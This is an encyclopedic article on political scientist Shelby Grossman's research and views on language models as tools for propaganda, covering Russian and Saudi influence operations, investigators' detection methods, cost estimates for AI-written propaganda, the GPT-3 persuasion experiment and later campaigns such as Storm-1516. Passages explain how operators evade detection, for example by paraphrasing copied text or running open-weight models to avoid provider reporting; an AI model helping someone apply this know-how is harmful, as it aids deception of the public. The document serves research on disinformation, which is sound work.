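# Shelby Grossman's views on language models as tools for propaganda and disinformation

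## Who Shelby Grossman is, and how influence operations worked before language models

Shelby Grossman is a political scientist who has studied how governments, and the firms they hire, use social media to deceive people. Since 2021 Grossman has also written and spoken about how this deception changes when software can write the text. Before taking up that question, Grossman spent about two years investigating real campaigns aimed at Libya, Sudan, Syria and elsewhere. Grossman later co-ran an experiment on whether American readers believe machine-written propaganda. Grossman did most of this work with others, so it is often unclear how far a given claim is Grossman's own.

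Grossman earned a doctorate in government at Harvard in 2016, spent a postdoctoral year at Stanford and taught political science at the University of Memphis from 2017 to 2019. Grossman then became a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a research group on online abuse, and co-edited SIO's peer-reviewed *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. According to the staff list in *About the Howard Center*, Grossman joined the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism in 2025 as a Professor of Practice. The center is part of Arizona State University's journalism school and trains students in investigative reporting. Cronkite News, the school's news outlet, credits Grossman as a project editor on one of its investigations.

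SIO opened in 2019 under Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, and studied how people misuse social platforms, from child exploitation to false claims about elections and vaccines. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* first reported that the group was winding down and would do no more election research. This followed lawsuits from conservative groups and subpoenas from House Republicans who called its work censorship. Stanford denied that the group was being dismantled, and a university spokesperson quoted in Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) said its child-safety work, journal and annual conference would continue. That denial is hard to reconcile with The Washington Post's *Stanford’s top disinformation research group collapses under pressure*, which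 reported that only three staff members remained and that they would either leave or move to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center.

### Terms

An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to shape what a target audience believes, says or does. Propaganda is content that advances a political actor's aims, and it may be true, false or misleading. Disinformation covers only false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people.

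Shortly before Mozambique's 2019 election, a Russian-linked network set up Facebook pages that showed the incumbent president in front of large crowds. A photograph of a real rally used this way is propaganda but not disinformation. The deception is about who runs the page, so a fact-checker who looks only at the photograph will find nothing wrong. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience, whether or not the message is true.

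A language model is an AI system that writes new text in response to an instruction. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word of a document well. The finished model composes text one word at a time and can phrase the same point differently on each run. The experiment Grossman co-authored used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

### Who wrote the posts

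Before language models, a person had to write or copy every post. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, was the best-known employer of people who did this. Its staff posed as Black Americans and conservative activists around the 2016 US election. The agency ran its American campaign from St. Petersburg, and Grossman told the Africa Center, a US Defense Department institute, that much of what it posted on Twitter was in "very bad English". An operator who wanted better writing had to find people who knew the language and the place.

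The clearest case of an operator doing this comes from Grossman's first months at SIO. *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* (Grossman, Bush and DiResta, 2019) examined 73 Facebook pages and seven Instagram accounts aimed at six African countries. Facebook attributed them to entities tied to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Internet Research Agency and the Wagner mercenary group. Many of the pages posed as local news outlets. Most managers of the Libyan pages were in Egypt, and the team suspected that an Egyptian digital marketing firm ran the pages. In Sudan, the news site *Khartoum Star* appears to have advertised for four reporters working in Arabic and four in English.

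Speaking alone in the Africa Center interview, Grossman called this "franchising" and said it mattered because the content felt more local, the writing was better, and investigators had a much harder time spotting it. People would later attribute similar advantages to language models, but Prigozhin was already getting them by paying workers.

It is unclear whether the pages changed anyone's mind. They posted 48,000 times and drew more than 9.7 million interactions, which Grossman took as a sign that the content resonated. But Grossman doubted that all of the likes came from real people, and called the pages' effect "the million-dollar question". When one page claimed that Mozambique's opposition had agreed to let China dump nuclear waste in the country, some commenters called it fake news.

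Hiring outsiders also had political uses. *Outsourcing Disinformation* (Grossman and Ramali, 2020) starts from a case in December 2019, when Twitter suspended 88,000 accounts that promoted Saudi government positions. Twitter attributed the network to Smaat, a Saudi marketing company, rather than to the state. Much of the appeal of outsourcing is that a government can blame a rogue contractor, and can hire another firm if a platform bans the first. Grossman and Ramali also cite cheap labour and local knowledge. They see a weakness in these firms' reliance on ordinary clients as well. Smaat's accounts defended Dunkin' Donuts as well as attacking the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, so campaigners could press such brands to take their business elsewhere.

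Russian military intelligence, the GRU, took a different approach and invented the authors. A 2019 white paper by Renée DiResta and Grossman, which SIO outlined in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks*, traces the method step by step:

1. The GRU set up a think tank or news site and published an article there under the name of a made-up writer.
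2. The made-up writer then offered the piece to independent websites with similar politics.
3. Other accounts posted it to Twitter, Reddit and similar platforms, by which time it seemed to come from somewhere more respectable than an unknown blog.

One such outlet, the Inside Syria Media Center, had six invented authors, and DiResta and Grossman counted 142 web domains that reposted its articles. Its Facebook page averaged only 0.1 likes per post over 5,367 posts. The writing was evidently good enough for sympathetic editors, but the GRU lacked an audience on Facebook, and cheaper text would not obviously have given it one.

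### How investigators caught them

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues describe copied text as a frequent reason why influence campaigns come to light. In 2021 Grossman and two co-authors observed that disinformation websites often fill out their pages with articles plagiarised from elsewhere. An investigator can put a distinctive sentence in quotation marks and search for other pages that contain it. The search may find the original article, which exposes the site as a fake newsroom, or several supposedly unrelated sites running the same text, which suggests a common owner. This method would have exposed the Libyan pages, since about 200 posts appeared word for word on more than one of them.

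The method is less useful when text is paraphrased, as it already was on the Central African pages in the same Prigozhin network. Their short articles were mostly rewrites of pieces from other local sources, which staff could produce without a language model. Grossman and colleagues could see that the same material kept coming back, but they could not measure how much because so few posts used identical wording.

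Photographs gave operators away in much the same way. Operators needed faces for their fake profiles and often took them from real people's dating profiles. A reverse image search looks for other pages that show the same picture. In a hypothetical case, if a supposed journalist in Damascus has the same face as a dentist in Ohio, the journalist is probably fake. This technique was becoming less effective before machine-written text became a worry. By 2021, even fairly unsophisticated campaigns had used AI-generated faces, which have no original to find.

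Some operators copied an entire identity. One page in the Sudanese set, which had a single follower, presented itself as a political party and used the same name and profile photo as a page several years older.

Small language errors were also clues. Goldstein and colleagues mention misused idioms, a grammatical mistake repeated across accounts, and a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. These clues depend on the writer being a foreigner, so they disappear when the operator hires local writers.

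That leaves behavioural signals, meaning signs of coordination in how accounts act as opposed to what they write. The 11 Libyan pages had plenty:

- Six of them dated from the same day, 25 December 2018, and the other five from three days within the following month.
- All but one listed "Journalist" in the About section, and ten left the rest of that section blank.
- None had a manager in Libya, though all claimed to be Libyan.
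- Their follower counts jumped at the same moments, at least four times. A single page might jump because it had bought an advertisement, but Grossman found it suspicious that whole clusters did so together.

Platforms act on this sort of evidence. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, suspended a network of 42 pages, nine groups, 259 profiles and 107 Instagram accounts. Shelby Grossman, Nadine J and colleagues (2022), who analysed part of the network for SIO, note that Meta suspended it for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, not for the content of the posts.

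The Libyan case suggests that investigators did not have the problem under control even before AI. SIO found those pages because the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative organisation, passed on an internal document in which Wagner boasted of creating them. After the analysis, the team asked whether it could have tied the pages to Russia without the leak. In the Africa Center interview, Grossman said no: "That's how good they are." From the signals above, investigators could tell that the pages belonged together, but not who was behind them. A Libyan user who checked where the managers lived would have seen Egypt, which is unremarkable because many Libyans live there.

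Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations between 2016 and early 2023, but Goldstein and colleagues think this is probably an undercount, because it includes only operations that someone found and made public. The known cases therefore lean towards careless operations, which makes the old detection methods look better than they were. A well-funded operator could already avoid most of the giveaways. The main open question about language models is whether they let poorer or lazier operators do the same.

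### What Grossman has said about AI, and when

The public record on language models and propaganda is short:

- **August 2021.** A chapter on misuse, written with two co-authors, in a long Stanford report on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include GPT-3. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted Grossman's contribution on its research page.
- **11 April 2023.** A seminar at Stanford, with Grossman as speaker and Stamos as moderator, on the experiment with GPT-3. The announcement is the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Can AI Write Persuasive Propaganda?* (2023).
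- **6 June 2023.** An article in Washington Monthly (2023) that quotes Grossman on whether anyone can detect AI-written propaganda.
- **29 June 2023.** An NPR story, Michigan Public's *AI-generated text is hard to spot* (2023), with one sentence from Grossman on what such text offers propagandists.
- **10 September 2023.** A podcast interview with Rebecca Rand about the experiment, in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Problem of Disinformation* (2023).
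- **20 February 2024.** The journal paper on the experiment, by Grossman, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*
- **September 2024.** A policy brief drawn from the paper, by Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024), *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, with two further co-authors.

Grossman speaks in person only in the seminar, the two press quotations and the podcast. These sources are less independent than their dates make them look. Washington Monthly drew on a webinar that Grossman and Stamos gave in mid-April 2023, and NPR drew on a recent talk by the same pair, so both quotations probably come from the April seminar. The chapter, the paper and the brief are joint texts. SIO's web page for the paper lists DiResta as a co-author where the seminar announcement and the policy brief list Stamos.

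A well-known January 2023 report by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues covers much of the same ground, but it does not belong on the list because Grossman is not an author. The report came out of a collaboration between Georgetown University, OpenAI and SIO, and it names her as a participant in an October 2021 workshop. Its authors state that it does not necessarily reflect the participants' views, so it is evidence of what Grossman's colleagues thought.

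A search found no statements by Grossman on the subject from 2025 or 2026, so Grossman's recorded views date from a period when discussions of language models usually referred to GPT-3 and the first versions of ChatGPT.

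## What Grossman says language models change for propagandists

Grossman's fullest statement on this question is the 2021 chapter on misuse, written with two co-authors. The three define misuse as using a model for its normal purpose, such as writing text, in order to harm someone. A propagandist can therefore misuse a model without hacking anything, for example by asking it for a news article in good French. In the chapter, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT, they predict that models will make propaganda better written, cheaper and easier to adapt to particular readers.

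### Fluent writing without local writers

An operation that hires native speakers avoids the language errors that give foreign staff away, but each of those writers has seen a job offer, exchanged emails with a supposed editor and received money. The chapter treats what these writers know as a real risk to operational security, the operation's ability to keep its workings secret.

PeaceData, a Russian-run website that Facebook exposed in September 2020, had this problem. Its fake editors, who had AI-generated faces, recruited real freelancers who apparently didn't know who they were working for. CNN (2020) interviewed one of them, Jack Delaney, who had lost a restaurant job in the pandemic and wrote three articles for an "editor" called Alex Lacusta. Nimmo, François and colleagues write in *IRA Again* that hiring such people lowered the risk of basic language errors but created "a pool of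 witnesses". The operators made mistakes when they handled text themselves, and once republished an article with "reduse" in the headline. Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* later drew on six of the writers and their emails to describe how the site recruited people and sometimes pushed them to add political angles.

But the writers do not seem to have brought the site down, since Facebook started its investigation after a tip from the FBI. PeaceData therefore supports the claim that freelancers can reveal a lot about an operation once someone else has found it, which is weaker than the chapter's claim.

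Eight months before the chapter, Grossman and Ramali had described outsourcing as a way for governments to hide their involvement. This is compatible with the chapter's position, because a contractor conceals the client's name from the public but also adds people who might reveal it. According to the chapter, a model provides fluent text in many languages without adding those people.

This may be what Grossman meant at the April 2023 seminar by saying that AI-generated text "might be the best of both worlds" for propagandists. The June 2023 NPR story quotes the remark without explaining it, and no recording or transcript of the seminar seems to be public. In the chapter, a model provides both content that resonates and an operation that stays secret. The NPR story suggests another possible reading. In it, Darren Linvill, who investigates influence campaigns at Clemson University, points out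 that posting a thousand slightly different versions of a message is much safer than posting the same one a thousand times, which is an easy way to get caught.

According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the seminar, GPT-3's propaganda became more persuasive when a person fluent in English edited the prompt or curated the output. An operator who wants that improvement still needs someone fluent in English, but one trusted employee could do the work, whereas PeaceData relied on strangers.

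### What the writing costs

The chapter gives two figures for the cost of propaganda written by people. A Russian operation that targeted Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and Russian operators paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. Press accounts of PeaceData report similar payments. Delaney got $100, and Reuters found payments of up to $250. Grossman and the two co-authors accept that a model like GPT-3 makes mistakes, but they argue that an operator will find it easier to hire a few editors to fix them than to hire writers.

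The $12.2 million figure is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, gives it as the agency's operational budget for the whole year. The agency was part of a wider Russian effort called Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and EU citizens. The U.S. Department of Justice says that only a portion of Lakhta's money was directed at the United States, and that the American expenses included activists, advertisements, domain names and proxy servers. A language model replaces none of those. Techdirt's *New Whistleblowers Highlight How Russia's Information War On U.S. Was Larger* (2017) cites a much lower estimate from the Russian business site RBC, which put the American operations at $2.3 million over two years, most of it spent on Russian staff. That estimate is closer to the spending that a language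 model could reduce.

The per-article prices are more useful. As an illustration, with invented figures for the AI side, suppose a site needs 500 articles. PeaceData published roughly that many in English, although it copied some of them.

- **Freelancers.** At $75 to $200 each, 500 articles cost $37,500 to $100,000.
- **A model and an editor.** The editor earns $20 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each draft and throws half of the drafts away. Each usable article then takes half an hour and costs $10, so 500 cost $5,000. Computing adds less than $100 at 2023 prices.

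The operator saves between $32,500 and $95,000. That would matter to a small operation, but it is less than 1% of an agency's $12.2 million budget, so a well-funded state gains little unless it uses the cheaper text to publish far more.

### Why a model with many bad outputs can still save money

Micah Musser, a research analyst at Georgetown University, worked through the argument about editors in detail in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The paper compares paying people to write short social media posts with paying them to review a model's drafts. Press reports on Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of 44 cents per post. Running a model costs between 0.06 and 2.4 cents per post.

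Suppose a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and can write *n* posts in that time, so a handwritten post costs *w/n*. The same worker reviews drafts *s* times faster than writing them, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable. If running the model costs *c* per draft, the model is cheaper when

(*w*/(*sn*) + *c*) / *p* < *w*/*n*

Dividing by *p* accounts for rejected drafts, which the operator also pays for. Since *c* is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly *s* × *p* > 1. A reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer therefore saves money if more than one draft in five is usable.

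As a made-up example, if a worker earns $5 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, each post costs 50 cents. If the worker instead reviews 50 drafts an hour and keeps 15, the labour cost falls to about 33 cents per post, even though 70% of the drafts were useless.

Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists review than write, so Musser borrowed a range from studies of programmers who check AI-suggested code. Across 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, a language model became worth using, on average, when about 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, an operator who posted ten million times would save more than $3 million and cut the cost of each post by about two thirds. Musser notes that 16 of 18 articles (89%) in the GPT-3 experiment Grossman co-authored made the intended point, though making the intended point is a low standard for "usable".

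Checking code differs from checking propaganda, so the 25% figure is a rough guide at best. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and reaching readers, which Musser says may be larger than the cost of writing. It still supports the chapter's basic claim that a few editors can replace many writers, and it doesn't assume a very good model.

Most states could probably afford to train their own model, as the chapter says, but by Musser's estimates they would rarely have a reason to. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator can adapt an existing free model for $600, and training a better one for $4.6 million pays off only if the operator produces more than about 410 million posts.

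At the 2023 seminar, Alex Stamos went further than the chapter does. Washington Monthly quotes him as saying that the marginal cost of creating content (the cost of one more item) "has gone effectively to zero". The chapter says only that models will lower these costs substantially, and Grossman is not on record as saying that they vanish. By Musser's figures, Stamos is nearly right about text that nobody checks. Once a person reviews each post, wages again make up most of the cost. Musser puts the largest saving at about 70%, which would bring a 44-cent post down to around 13 cents.

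### One message for several audiences

The chapter's example of personalisation is a Russian effort to build American support for leaving Syria. The operators told Black Lives Matter activists that the United States should attend to the problems of Black Americans instead, then repackaged the message for Texas secessionists.

Renée DiResta, who led the study behind this example, told Texas Monthly that the version for Texans was that fewer refugees would come if the United States left Syria. The Internet Research Agency already ran a Facebook page called Heart of Texas, full of sunsets and longhorn cattle. The agency posted a photograph of refugees there, asked in the headline whether Texas should accept them, and answered "NO!" in red. In posts shown to liberals, it asked why nobody was helping the refugees. DiResta and colleagues found that Syria was one of only two themes the agency pushed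 in all the communities it targeted.

All of this took staff time, because someone had to learn what each group cared about and write for it. With a language model, an operator can state the point once, add a description of the audience or a few sample posts, and ask for a new version. According to the chapter, operators are likely to do this on a large scale and to tailor text to single individuals, which would make harassment and extortion more effective. At the seminar, Stamos described a similar use in political advertising, in which a system produces 1,000 possible ads and a campaign tests them on up to 100 segments of the public.

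But operators could already sound like the people they were targeting easily, by copying them. DiResta told Texas Monthly in 2018 that the Russians rarely made their own content any more and mostly amplified what Americans had written. A post by a real Texan doesn't need adapting for Texans, but an investigator can search for the original. A model may therefore help more by rewording copied material than by tailoring it better. The chapter also gives no evidence that tailored propaganda persuades people more than generic propaganda.

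### What investigators found in 2025 and 2026

The prediction about language has mostly come true. In July 2024, an NPR reporter said in an interview carried by WUWF (2024) that AI often helped foreign operators avoid the bad grammar and mistranslated idioms that used to expose them. The reporter added that some operators were sloppy enough to publish parts of their prompts.

The best evidence on this comes from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian campaign. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of its fake news sites published in the year to December 2025. Using a language model, they found traces of the instructions behind the articles on 50 of the 84 sites. They also found stray English in 42 articles, including "Toutef however" where a French writer would put *toutefois*. One article still contained a model-generated checklist of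 ten completed tasks, which included condemning President Macron, speaking well of Putin and removing references to other media.

These mistakes suggest that nobody read the articles before they went online, and they are not the kind a Russian would make writing in French. This operator therefore seems to have skipped the editors that both the chapter and Musser assumed. But Icard and colleagues flagged only 238 articles, or 9%. The rest had no such obvious trace, though the collection as a whole was vaguer than a comparison set from the French press and had about a third as many quoted sentences.

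There are no published financial accounts for the campaign, so its savings are a guess. At the freelance rates in the 2021 chapter, 2,646 articles would have cost between about $198,000 and $529,000. Tests by Icard and colleagues suggest that the campaign used Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, so a large saving is plausible. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that operators now work with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. That fits the prediction, but it is an official's judgement and doesn't show what anyone paid.

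Operators also still hire people. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and recruit unwitting employees, as part of a campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. A model should have been able to produce fluent text without those employees, so its operators may have wanted real people who could attend meetings or answer a journalist's call.

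The Latin American operation also shows a weakness in the chapter's argument about secrecy, since it became public because OpenAI reported it. An operator who replaces freelancers with ChatGPT no longer has to worry about freelancers exposing the operation, but the company that runs the model can expose it instead. Olejnik (2025) argues in *AI Propaganda Factories* that hosted systems are poorly suited to long covert operations for this reason. The chapter's argument is stronger for open-weight models that operators run on their own machines.

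There is less evidence of personalisation. The checklist in the Storm-1516 article included attacks on Macron and attention to France's economic problems, which tailors the text to a whole country and is much cruder than the Syria messages of 2016. The newer worry is about entire campaigns. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak that AI agents now make these easy to run, from reconnaissance to distribution, whereas the 2021 chapter dealt only with content.

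## Do the persuasion results imply a large real-world threat?

Cheap, fluent propaganda is only useful if people read it and it influences them. In a survey experiment, Grossman and four co-authors found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could write propaganda nearly as convincing as articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns. But they showed every participant an article and asked for an opinion straight away, so the results can't show how many people such propaganda would reach or how long they would believe it. Later studies suggest that getting attention is harder than influencing readers, and one Russian campaign that did get attention relied mainly on paid influencers.

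### The experiment

Goldstein and colleagues started with six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to show the style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all, and the team discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long.

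The team also summed up each original in a one-sentence thesis, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated how much they agreed with these theses. Each person rated the theses on four topics without reading anything, as a control, then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses.

| What people read | Agreed or strongly agreed | Difference from no article |
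| --- | --- | --- |
| No article | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | +23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | +19.1 points |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | +21.2 points |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% | +22.0 points |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three articles | 52.7% | +28.3 points |

With almost no human help, GPT-3 produced articles that had about 83% of the effect of the originals. After the team removed the two stray articles or improved the prompts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The effects were similar across parties, demographic groups and news habits.

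The results varied more by topic. According to NPR's June 2023 story, about 10% of people who read nothing believed the false claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Almost half believed it after reading the original article, and the figure for GPT-3's articles was more than ten points lower. Only two of GPT-3's three border-wall articles did significantly worse than the original, so the model seems to have been unreliable on that topic rather than incapable. On the claim that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, agreement rose from under 35% to 63% among people who read the original and 60% among those who read GPT-3's version.

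The team got the 52.7% figure by editing the prompts and then keeping, for each topic, whichever of the three articles had scored highest in the survey. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a university article about the study, misdescribes the second step as discarding articles that failed to make their point. Tom Stafford, who reviewed the study in a newsletter on human reasoning, objects that dropping the lower-scoring articles has to raise the average.

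Some of the gain is probably also luck. If the readers were split evenly among the six originals and 36 GPT-3 articles, each article had about 390 readers and its score had a standard error of about 2.5 points. The highest-scoring of three equally good articles would then beat their average by about 2 points. A propagandist could get the rest of the gain by testing drafts on an audience, as advertisers do, but someone relying on their own judgment would probably gain less.

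### Reasons to think the real effect is larger or smaller

In their 2024 policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues write that the experiment "likely underestimates the persuasive potential" of language models. The paper makes the same case a little more cautiously. Both are joint texts, so Grossman shares the argument, which has three parts:

- **Newer models.** GPT-4 and its successors write better than GPT-3.
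- **Repetition.** The experiment tested one article, but a propagandist could publish many that make the same point in different words.
- **Freed resources.** Time and money saved on writing could go into fake accounts and websites that look credible.

The first point is surely right, but it may not add much. GPT-3 was already nearly as persuasive as the human propagandists, and they were not very good, since only 52.4% of readers thought the original articles were well written. A newer model would have to do much better than the propagandists did to make a large difference. Repetition only works if the same person sees several of the articles, which depends on reach.

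Goldstein was more guarded when speaking alone. He told Stanford HAI that the topics were foreign-policy issues on which people may know little, and that AI propaganda might move opinions less on something like a voter's choice of candidate. The team had picked such topics to avoid fixed opinions. Hanks (2024), in *Study*, quotes Goldstein as saying that the impact is limited if models write for news sites "that nobody visits". Michael Tomz, a Stanford political scientist and another co-author, told Stanford HAI that small effects can matter because elections are often close. Tomz was more worried about fake video and audio than about text.

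Neither article quotes Grossman. Grossman co-wrote the joint texts, which present the experiment as an underestimate, but those texts don't show what Grossman thought of Goldstein's reservations.

Stafford has a more basic doubt about whether the survey measured persuasion at all. People in the control condition read nothing, while everyone else read an article making a claim and then answered a question about whether the claim was true. Someone with no stake in the matter might reasonably agree because they had just been told so. The border-wall result fits this explanation, since few Americans would have had any information on Saudi funding apart from the article. So does the finding that only 38.7% of readers called the original propaganda trustworthy, fewer than agreed with it.

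This objection has little effect on the comparison between GPT-3 and human writers, because both sets of readers were under the same pressure to agree. But it does undermine the increase of around 20 points over the control. A second survey some weeks later would have shown how much of that increase lasted.

### The distribution argument

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think the cost of making propaganda was never the main obstacle. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), they argue that getting false content into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI doesn't lower the cost of distribution.

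Their example is an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic in 2023 and moved the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well.

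An article's effect depends heavily on how many people read it. If an article were as persuasive as GPT-3's were, 19 more readers in every 100 would agree with it, so it would persuade 38 people out of 200. Writing it for free wouldn't change that number, but reaching 20,000 readers would raise it to 3,800.

After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their view against 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. In many of these, candidates used AI to improve their own campaign material. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary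 editing or actors, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the US election.

This is good evidence about individual images, recordings and videos. It is weaker evidence against the argument in the 2021 chapter Grossman co-wrote, which is about text in bulk. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake video, but such costs add up over thousands of articles. WIRED's list also includes only cases that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice a fake recording of a president than a dull news site full of rewritten articles.

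Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that more misinformation makes little difference because the people who consume it mostly agree with it already. The GPT-3 experiment can't settle this because it used topics on which most people had no firm view.

### What happened when a propaganda site adopted AI

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, can be compared before and after it started using AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. At first, the site copied stories word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American partisan site. Around 20 September, it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because one article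 included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch and using those would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

The site also seems to have covered a wider range of subjects. The average article's score for topic breadth, estimated with a statistical model of the site's vocabulary, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The score measures only how much individual articles mixed topics, but the site also drew on more sources than before. The operators could use the language model to give a neutral story the slant they wanted, whereas earlier they had to find stories that already had it.

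To test persuasion, the team showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This test extends the GPT-3 experiment to articles that a real operation published, but it has the same main weakness, which is that people answered right after reading.

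DC Weekly doesn't clearly support either side's argument. Its operators were already stealing their text, so AI can't have saved them writers' wages. Instead, it gave them text that investigators could no longer trace by searching for a distinctive sentence. The study has no figures on how many people read the site, so a 2.4-fold increase in articles might have added very little influence. The researchers think that most of the articles were there to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that a few invented stories would seem credible. But tens of thousands of people on social media repeated one of those stories, which claimed that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

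### More content, few readers

A wider review by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined well-documented operations, most of them linked to Russia or China, and found that AI had made them faster and larger but not better. The operations produced broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and templated websites. One Chinese network republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN under other names but left the CGTN logo on some pictures. Judging by visible engagement, these campaigns reached few real people. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that early research, including the January 2023 report by Grossman's colleagues, largely overstated how sophisticated such operations would become.

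Graphika's review probably leans towards careless operations, as any review of known operations does. Engagement can also be hard to interpret. At least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers had 120 million views in total, yet Graphika says they failed to gain organic engagement. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, got minimal engagement on its posts, but Graphika notes that the French government's agency for foreign digital interference credited it with very high visibility.

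Operators may also be improving. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* analyzes pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and reports that they now use AI more carefully, partly to stand out from low-quality AI content. This is weak evidence because the company was promoting its own report, but it's a reason not to treat Graphika's 2025 finding as permanent.

### Attention without persuasion

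Storm-1516, the campaign behind the fake French news sites, shows what an operation can achieve once it has distribution. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) followed 11 of its false stories between July 2023 and December 2024. In all of them, Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought something extravagant, such as a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery.

These stories are convenient to study because almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Bugattis together before. For each story, the researchers measured the share of X posts about Zelensky that contained the story's keywords, and compared the weeks after its release with the four weeks before. They did the same for Google searches. They also had a language model classify 40,000 posts to see whether talk of corruption in general went up.

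| | Before release | Release week | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts with the story's keywords | about 0% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points |
| Posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | no clear change |
| Searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points |

The effects were large but brief. Talk of corruption was 6.8 points above normal in 11 of the study's 78 weeks. Averaged over the whole period, that is an increase of about one point, which made such talk roughly 10% more common than it would otherwise have been. These 11 stories were only 17% of the campaign's known output, so the effect across all its subjects may be larger. Fact-checkers covered nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the corruption theme outnumbered posts debunking it by more than 27 to 1.

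None of this shows that anyone changed their mind, and the researchers say persuasion may not have been the aim. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill explains that politicians may respond to what they think their supporters believe, and that they judge this partly by what people are talking about. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story on X while arguing against funding Ukraine. If Linvill is right, measuring agreement with a thesis, as both survey experiments did, is the wrong way to test this kind of campaign.

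AI's part in this success is unclear, because Warren and colleagues did not test it and attribute the spread mainly to paid influencers with large followings. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution matters most. But distribution can also be quite cheap, as suggested by a CNN report that Warren and colleagues cite, in which one American influencer said a Russian agent had paid $100 for posting a fake video. At that price, the $32,500 to $95,000 that a model might save on 500 articles would buy 325 to 950 posts. One influencer's fee is weak evidence of typical prices, but it makes the joint authors' point about freed resources more plausible.

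According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), in the first quarter of 2026 the campaign produced false stories at twice the previous year's rate. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian military intelligence unit paid for its servers and AI tools.

### Conversations with chatbots

In a March 2023 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation, which can persuade people much better than a one-off message. The GPT-3 experiment did not test this, because its participants only read articles.

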